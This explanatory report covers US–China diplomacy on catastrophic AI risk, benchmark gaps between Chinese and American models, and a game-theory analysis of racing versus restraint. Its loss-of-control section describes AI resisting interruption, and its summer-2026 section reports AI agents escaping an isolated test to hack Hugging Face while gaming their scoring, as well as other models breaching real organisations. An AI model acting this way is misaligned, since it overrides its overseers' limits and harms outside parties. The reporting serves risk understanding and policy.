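# US–China cooperation on existential risk from AI: proposals, obstacles and the politics of engaging Chinese scientists

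## What are the United States and China being asked to cooperate on?

The United States and China build the most capable AI systems in the world. Some scientists, company heads and officials in both countries believe that such systems could one day cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and they want the two governments to work together to prevent this. Researchers call a danger of this size an existential risk.

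The requests range from modest ones, such as comparing notes on cybersecurity, to the boldest, slowing the development of frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time). Supporters and opponents often misunderstand each other because they have different dangers in mind, of which there are at least four.

### Four dangers

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The fear is mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, which nobody has yet built. Experts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, from September 2026, worry that such a system could come to treat people as rivals for resources. This could happen without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption.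 A system that pursues its goal single-mindedly therefore has a reason to acquire resources and keep people from interrupting it, and one more capable than its overseers might succeed. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told CBS News in a paper that the danger of extinction was "growing by the day".

A model does not have to be superintelligent to help non-state groups, such as terrorists or criminal gangs, make a pathogen or break into a computer system. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how close models are to being able to give such help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In cybersecurity, models had gone from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to completing some that typically require ten years' experience.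 Good answers are weaker evidence of danger in biology than in cybersecurity, because a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

Armed forces may also rely on AI's judgement in tasks where a mistake could be fatal, such as choosing targets, reading early-warning data, or advising a president who has minutes to decide whether incoming missiles are real. The software might misread an unfamiliar radar return. Officers under time pressure might approve whatever it recommends.

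AI can lead to war through human miscalculation even when no AI is in the chain of command. A government might mistake an AI-driven intrusion into its networks for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Or it might become convinced that its rival is months away from a decisive lead in AI and strike before that happens.

Of these, only loss of control is existential in itself. An engineered pandemic could kill millions, but specialists disagree about whether any pathogen could permanently damage humanity as a whole. A cyberattack would not do so, however severe it was. Military AI and miscalculation could do so only by causing a large nuclear war, and scholars also disagree about whether humanity would recover from one.

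Many experts doubt that AI poses an existential danger. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has dismissed the idea for years. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through society slowly, much as electricity did, and that people will keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Doubters point out that the argument for extinction depends on several steps that no one has fully observed: that superintelligence is feasible, that its goals would diverge from ours, and that it could defeat every attempt to stop it. This objection doesn't apply to the other dangers, so a government that considers superintelligence unrealistic can still want to keep AI out of nuclear command and away from terrorists.

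The dangers that governments find easiest to discuss are mostly the less extreme ones. Kwan Yee Ng, who heads international governance at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that the "low-hanging fruit" includes sharing good practice in cybersecurity and coordinating against misuse by terrorists or people seeking economic turmoil, who are a common enemy of both states. Nuclear command is also easier to discuss, because neither side wants software to start a war. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Loss of control over AI is harder to address because any serious remedy affects how fast each country develops the technology, which is exactly what they are competing over. Ng doubted that "a coordinated slowdown or grand international agreement" was the right way to engage Beijing.

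### Forms of cooperation

Diplomats call official talks between governments "track 1". Unofficial talks, or "track 2", bring together scientists and former officials who cannot commit their governments to anything. If serving officials also attend, the talks are called "track 1.5". Ng's list also includes low-level government talks at which specialists would exchange detailed technical information. These would be much more modest than a summit but probably more useful to engineers.

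A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that makes each side less likely to misread the other. Neither side has to give up any capability. A treaty that required them to do so would need verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is complying.

Some forms of restraint need no agreement. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel," in which each country keeps advancing the technology while reducing the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does.

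### Why these two countries

Silicon Valley and China are the main places where developers push the frontier of AI. The gap between them matters because it determines how long a danger that first appears in one country stays there. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has the most direct measurement. It combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one Capabilities Index. For each day, it calculates how long ago the best American model reached the level of the best Chinese model. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and the best Chinese model was an average of seven months behind, with a low of four and a high of 14.

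Epoch AI's newer figure, from May 2026, is four months, but it measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers. This overlaps heavily with the comparison between Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The May test is also lenient, because it counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the older one is significantly better. When Epoch requires the open model to score higher, the gap is six months.

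Governments have also run their own tests. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. It was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested by then. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were only two months old. The results differ because the tests used different problems. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on a mathematics competition, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private software test that CAISI had built. Private tests are better evidence because a developer can tune a model towards public ones, even unintentionally. As a US government body, CAISI has a stake in the comparison with China, though it says it fixed its set of tests in advance.

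*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found them level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about any other capability.

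Chinese and American headlines have sometimes given a quite different account. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) covered the July release of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot that had beaten the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reported a performance gap of 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported one of around 3%.

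These numbers can all be right, because the same gap can be measured as a percentage or in months. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, about 5% below the 159.4 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week. But Google had already passed Kimi's score in November 2025, so Kimi was also at least five months behind. Percentages make any gap between strong models look tiny, and they do not mean much because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Months are more useful for anyone who wants to know how soon a capability will spread.

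UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release and found that it still trailed the best American models in cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 problems that asked for a working exploit of a web browser's engine, it never achieved full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, which made the attack easier for every model.

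By autumn, estimates of the gap had settled at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave that range for cyber skills in October, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses it for AI in general. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expected that the gap might widen to as much as nine months. The causes he listed included US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

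All of these figures leave out a good deal:

- Laboratories hold some of their best models back, and nobody outside can score what nobody outside can use. Epoch warns that its May estimate may be too low for this reason.
- A lag in months says little about how well China would do alone. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work closely, through distillation and other routes.
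- The stock of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, is far more lopsided than the scores. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American total at roughly 16 times the Chinese one.
- Price and popularity follow their own course. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, describes a test in which models built the same web shop: Kimi K3 charged $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 charged $48.99. Airbnb and DoorDash are among the American firms that use Chinese models.

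These benchmarks measure how skilful a model is, not whether people could keep control of it. A more skilful model may be safer or more dangerous than the last.

Still, 80,000 Hours concludes that Americans should expect whatever worries them about their own best model today to come from China only about six months later. The Chinese model's weights will probably be published. AISI explains that published weights can't be recalled, and that users can strip out the safeguards and run copies that no one can monitor. Washington therefore has an interest in what Chinese laboratories release, and Beijing has at least as much interest in what American laboratories build first.

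### The summer of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the test would score them.

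At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed another case, in which three of its models breached three real organisations during faulty tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

None of this was loss of control in the full sense, since people found out and stepped in. But the delay should interest diplomats. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had a week to decide who had attacked it and why before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible.

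The laboratories, which had long cited Chinese competition as a reason for speed, then began to ask for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and El Financiero counts xAI, Elon Musk's company, among the supporters of some kind of slowdown. But Amodei also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global governance of AI.

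Neither government adopted the idea of slowing AI development. Donald Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News, and Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told the broadcaster that Beijing sees talk of slowing down as an American bid for technological dominance. But Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in May, and after they met again in Washington in late September, their governments announced a smaller step, a direct line for serious AI incidents.

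## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The incident channel is the newest of roughly half a dozen official steps that the United States and China have taken on AI since November 2023. None is legally binding. Most are recorded only in readouts, the meeting summaries each government writes for itself, and two readouts of the same conversation can differ in important ways.

### Bletchley to Lima, 2023–2024

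At the AI safety summit that the British government opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, both spoke at the summit. The declaration warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident. It singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and it mentioned the problem of keeping AI in line with what people intend. The countries promised to study these risks together and to keep meeting, but they set no limits on any model.

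Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at an estate in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Both governments included the agreement in their readouts of the meeting.

The talks consisted of a single meeting, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said that they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Officials spoke that August of a second round, but it never took place.

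In 2024 each country backed the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution, in March, was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, in July, was about helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Neither covers military uses or requires developers to change anything about a frontier model.

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to both governments' readouts, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Two months earlier, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a document with similar language about nuclear weapons, so Xi's agreement was a small but real change.

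Both governments put the Lima statement in writing, but it is narrow. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon and leaves out everything that informs the decision, such as the software that interprets early-warning data for the officers who advise a president. It also required no change from the Americans, whose stated policy since 2022 had been to keep a human in that decision.

### The lull of 2025

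Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day. In February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by fretting about safety. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States refused.

From April the two countries were also fighting a trade war, with tariffs of more than 100% on each side, and officials handling the relationship had to settle tariffs, rare earths and chips first. In July the two governments published AI plans within days of each other. The American plan aimed to win the race and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, while the Chinese plan proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

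Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and eased the trade war. The Chinese readout listed AI among several promising fields for cooperation, alongside telecoms fraud and infectious disease, but the two leaders set up no talks on it. Neither government had withdrawn the Lima statement, though they had stopped discussing the subject.

### From Beijing to Washington

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. The article, published a week before the return visit in September, reported little progress. Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. Trump had also accused China of stirring up American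 opposition to data centres. When reporters asked about coming talks on 7 September, Chinese officials said only that the two sides were in contact on AI, according to *中美将举行人工智能对话* (Li, 2026), published by a Chinese state news portal.

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that the governments were supposed to have held at least one session before Xi's visit. He said this now looked "entirely unlikely" and that the stalemate probably suited both leaders "just fine".

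On the weekend before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in the United States for an eighth round of trade talks. The first sign that they had discussed AI was a Xinhua report, published by China Daily on 21 September as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Three days later He Yadong, a spokesman for the Chinese commerce ministry, said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" there, under the regular arrangements for trade talks, but gave no agenda (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American side used the talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

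Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House published a fact sheet, and Stan quotes the part on AI. The two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange would take place by November 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they had also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

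*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives a nearly identical account. It describes a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", a next round in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The similarity suggests that the negotiators had settled the wording in advance, which makes the September deal firmer than most of what came before or after it.

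The two governments differ over what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence", and Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump said in November that Xi liked the new term too, but Chinese accounts of their meeting that week still used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks. The American term could mislead, because the administration uses it to mean AI in general. The dialogue therefore covers present-day chatbots and hacking agents as well as any future system that outthinks humanity.

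Neither government said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz adds that nobody had explained what kind of notice each side would owe the other.

The two governments also disagree about how the dialogue relates to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo Jiakun, its spokesman, called the UN the main channel and said that China was also willing to keep up exchanges with the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). This disagreement need not hinder a dialogue that only exchanges views,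 but it would be harder to ignore if the two governments wrote rules that they wanted other countries to follow.

Bessent was more ambitious, saying that future sessions could work out protocols for critical threats, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). He described this only as a possibility, and no Chinese official is on record as accepting that agenda.

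It was unclear whether the dialogue had begun. The commerce ministry considered a first session to have already taken place, and both governments called the November session the "next". But an Anadolu report in the Express Tribune called the November talks the first. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new mechanism would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the spokeswoman, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

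Her answer fits with a change in who runs these talks. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026, the two countries' chief trade negotiators, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. The advantage is that the trade negotiators already had a reason to keep meeting, whereas the Geneva talks relied on a separate channel and ended after one meeting. But the AI talks may now suffer whenever trade relations worsen.

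### Bessent's speech in New York

On the evening of 10 November Bessent spoke at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit group that promotes contact between the two countries. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) has the longest direct quotations in English. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its version agrees with *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, a report in the Indian newspaper Mint.

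Bessent said that Trump had directed him to begin "a new dialogue with China on SI" to protect both countries from the technology's risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He described a direct channel through which either side could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command".

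The part about testing was new. Good tests might catch a dangerous model before its release, whereas an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. The two countries could share testing methods without showing each other their models, though this might reveal which weaknesses their testers had learned to look for. Both governments also had release processes to compare. Over the summer, the Trump administration had come to accept a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models, and China already had a similar process, according to the Los Angeles Times.

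The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. He called 2026 a milestone year and offered to widen cooperation in trade, technology and contact between the two peoples, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV. The report's summary of his remarks includes no promise about testing or incidents. Phoenix also reported that Bessent planned to make "super intelligence" a main subject of his talks with Chinese officials at the APEC summit in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Mint, he also warned against illusions about how far apart the two countries were on AI.

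### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries had objected.

Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent gave the American account a day later, telling CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. He called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,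 Bessent says*). He added that the two countries would continue to compete regardless.

No written statement from the meeting contains this understanding, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The Czech site Centrum.cz points out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry's account includes the general line about human control but no specific limits on military systems.

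The two accounts are compatible. The principle that AI must always remain under human control covers military AI, and Bessent may have been reporting what Xi agreed to when Trump put it to him in those terms. But Beijing has not confirmed Bessent's account and has publicly stated only the general principle. Officials returning from a summit also have a strong incentive to make the results sound definite.

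Bessent also gave two different versions of the pledge in one interview. The first requires human involvement in any military decision that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Suppose a general approves an attack and then releases a swarm of drones that choose their own targets. The second version allows this because a human launched the operation, but the first doesn't, because the software then makes military decisions with nobody involved.

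Neither government has supplied these details, and much depends on them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two sides would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao, who works on China at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the principle but told VOA that without clear limits, officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also thought researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and should work them out "before paying a terrible price".

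The understanding is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is much weaker than for the Lima agreement, which both governments published.

Trump went further on 20 November, joking in the White House briefing room that "super intelligence" might be "too super" and saying that he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found no information on what the guardrails would be, when anyone would negotiate them or how they would apply to the two countries.

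Trump's statement was striking because in September he had called the fear of AI a hoax and written that the only protection the country needed was a strong and smart president. In Shenzhen, the same week as the briefing, he had promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said of AI that "we have to watch it". These remarks are consistent if he objects to rules from international bodies but not to a bargain between two presidents, roughly the distinction Kratsios had drawn. He may instead have been improvising. NPR notes that he was under pressure at home over a run of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Until there is a written text, neither explanation can be ruled out.

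### Did the dialogue meet in November?

By 4 December neither government appeared to have announced that the promised session had taken place.

Only UDN gave a date. It reported that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, evidently of November, and that the trade negotiators were preparing for it by discussing the agenda and participants in person and online. UDN cited no document, and there seems to be no official statement with that date. The 27th is also the day after Thanksgiving, which would have been an odd choice for an American delegation.

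Bessent's plan for Shenzhen suggests that the session may also have taken place quietly around the summit, where experts had told VOA in October to expect it. But none of the reports on the Trump–Xi meeting describes a separate AI session. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, ran on 24 November, after the summit, with a caption that still put the next dialogue in November. Abiri proposed that the two governments now discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

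A working group on farm trade, part of the same set of trade talks, first met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. The Chinese commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day and called the exchanges frank and constructive, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. If the AI session had met on the 27th under the same arrangements, a similar notice would probably have followed. Officials may prefer to keep talks about AI accidents quiet, but the most likely explanation for the silence is that the session was postponed. A delay of a few weeks would not mean much, but the Geneva talks ended without the second round that had been expected.

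Nobody outside the two governments can say who attended, if anyone did.

### Does the incident channel work?

There is no sign yet that the channel is operating. Speaking in New York more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were setting up. Neither government has named the office that would answer a message, and no one has reported a test or a real warning.

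An AI incident channel needs more than hardware, which is the easy part. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, described the other requirements in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and each would probably need technical staff for the job. They would also have to protect sensitive information well enough that officials would be willing to use the channel in a crisis.

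Domestic reporting comes first because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Even domestic reporting would not have helped in the first days after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents.

The threshold is harder than it looks, because specialists disagree about where it should be:

- Triolo would expect a notification when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July attack would have qualified.
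- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, thinks that the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack might not have qualified.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an incident touched nuclear command or something equally critical, she would want word to reach both leaders quickly.

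A low threshold for reporting incidents would give officials practice with the channel, but it would also require each country to tell its main rival about embarrassing failures. With a high threshold, officials might first use the channel during an emergency. Less serious incidents are already happening, and one has affected a foreign government. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health data.

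Some of the experts who spoke in October had modest hopes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. The two governments would have to meet even to achieve what Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described as the realistic aim, which was for each side to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

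### Written, spoken and announced

The two governments' agreements are written down only in a loose sense, and the more a commitment would restrict what either country does with AI, the less of it is in writing. At Bletchley and the UN, both governments endorsed the same text, along with many other countries. At Woodside, Lima and Washington, each published its own account of what the leaders had agreed, and the accounts matched. Only one side has reported the military understanding from Shenzhen, and the guardrails are a statement of what the two presidents intend to do.

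| Commitment | Where and when | Form | What had followed by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the risks of frontier AI together | Bletchley, November 2023 | Written, one shared text | More summits, no limits on models |
| Hold government talks on AI risks | Woodside, November 2023 | Written, in two readouts | One meeting, in Geneva |
| Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Lima, November 2024 | Written, in two readouts | No known follow-up |
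| Hold a regular dialogue on AI | Beijing, May 2026, and Washington, September 2026 | Announced in May, written in September | One session by Beijing's count; the November session is unconfirmed |
| Set up an incident channel | Washington, September 2026 | Written, in two accounts | No sign that it is operating |
| Exchange methods for testing models | Bessent in New York, November 2026 | Announced, as an American expectation | Nothing known |
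| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken, and reported only by the American side | No definitions and no means of checking |
| Create "joint guardrails" | Trump in Washington, November 2026 | Announced | No details |

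## Why might two rivals both gain from restraint?

None of these commitments yet obliges either country to slow its AI development. Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, gave the usual explanation in an essay quoted by CBS News. He wrote that the two countries "face a prisoner's dilemma", in which both would be safer if they held back, but each speeds up because it fears what the other will do.

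People who favour restraint think that the two governments could hold back out of self-interest, without any goodwill. Their argument has three premises:

1. If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, both countries would suffer, whichever of them had built it.
2. Racing leaves less time to learn how to keep such a system under control.
3. Neither country can remove the danger alone, because the other could still build the system.

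If these claims are right, both governments would do better by holding back together than by racing. It is harder to say whether either could safely hold back first.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim that both countries would suffer from a loss of control over AI is easy to defend if one accepts that such a loss is possible. Software crosses borders, and there is no particular reason to expect that a system that no longer obeyed its makers would harm only their country. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026 that alongside AI much smarter than people, it "would be very difficult for humans to maintain any relevance in society", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. But a smaller accident might hurt only one side. If an American AI agent brought down part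 of the American power grid, China would lose little and might gain. The shared interest is therefore strongest for the most extreme danger, for which the evidence is also weakest.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that racing shortens the time available for safety work, draws resources away from safety research and encourages secrecy. Competition between companies already has a similar effect. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), developers often cut short planned safety evaluations when a competitor announces a breakthrough. Still, extra time helps only if developers spend it on safety. Researchers also learn much of what they know about controlling AI from the strongest models, so years spent with weaker ones might teach them less than they hope. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued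 in 2024 that a large American lead would itself provide the necessary time.

A country can do something about the danger alone. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that a country which learned how to control advanced AI could similarly publish its methods. Its rival would have good reason to adopt them, since no government wants its own AI to escape. But the first country could not make its rival apply them, particularly if they were slow or expensive. Even joint action by the two countries might not be enough in the long run. A 2020 study they cite counted 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks as well as the most capable people. Several of the teams dismissed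 safety concerns.

Loss of control is one of the three risks in the paper's title. The other two are familiar from earlier arms races. A country that starts a race may lose it, and the race may lead to war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both governments could enter a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival to prevent it from gaining a decisive lead while its research appears harmless, but they think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

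The belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage makes a race to build it attractive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if this belief is correct, a race also raises the risk of both a great-power war and a loss of control. They conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### A worked example

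The difference between these dilemmas is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are purely illustrative.

Each country either races or holds back, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe and each gets 50. If only one races, catastrophe has probability p, and if it is avoided, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both race, catastrophe has a higher probability, q, and each gets 40 if it is avoided. The expected value of an outcome to a country is its payoff multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. With p at 10%, for example, racing alone is worth 90% of 80, or 72.

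| Value to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a catastrophe | 50 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Lower danger (p = 10%, q = 20%) | 50 | 72 | 18 | 32 |
| Higher danger (p = 40%, q = 60%) | 50 | 48 | 12 | 16 |

When the danger is lower, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, racing brings 72 and restraint 50; if the rival races, racing brings 32 and restraint 18. Both countries therefore race and get 32 each, although they could have had 50 each by holding back. Reassurance doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because Washington would gain 22 by racing even if it were certain that Beijing would hold back. An agreement would have to reduce the payoff from cheating by more than that, perhaps through sanctions or the likelihood that the other side would find out and race in return.

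When the danger is higher, a country whose rival holds back no longer does best by racing, which brings it 48, but by holding back too, which brings it 50. If the rival races, racing is still better, by 16 to 12. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Assurance can be enough in a stag hunt, because a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat.

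But restraint takes a lot of trust. A country that holds back gains 2 if its rival does the same and loses 4 if the rival races, so holding back makes sense only if its government is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will hold back too. A hostile government that considers its rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, and so values it at 0 instead of 20, has to be about 89% sure.

The prizes are the same in both games, and only the estimates of danger differ. A government that comes to fear the technology more may lose its reason to cheat, even if nobody offers it a better deal. In this example that happens once p passes 37.5%, a high threshold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. With p at 10%, the example is still a prisoner's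 dilemma, so each government still has a reason to cheat.

However, the threshold depends heavily on scoring a catastrophe as 0, and human extinction is surely worse than gaining nothing. If extinction counts as −300, racing alone is worth only 42 even when p is 10%, so restraint is the better choice.

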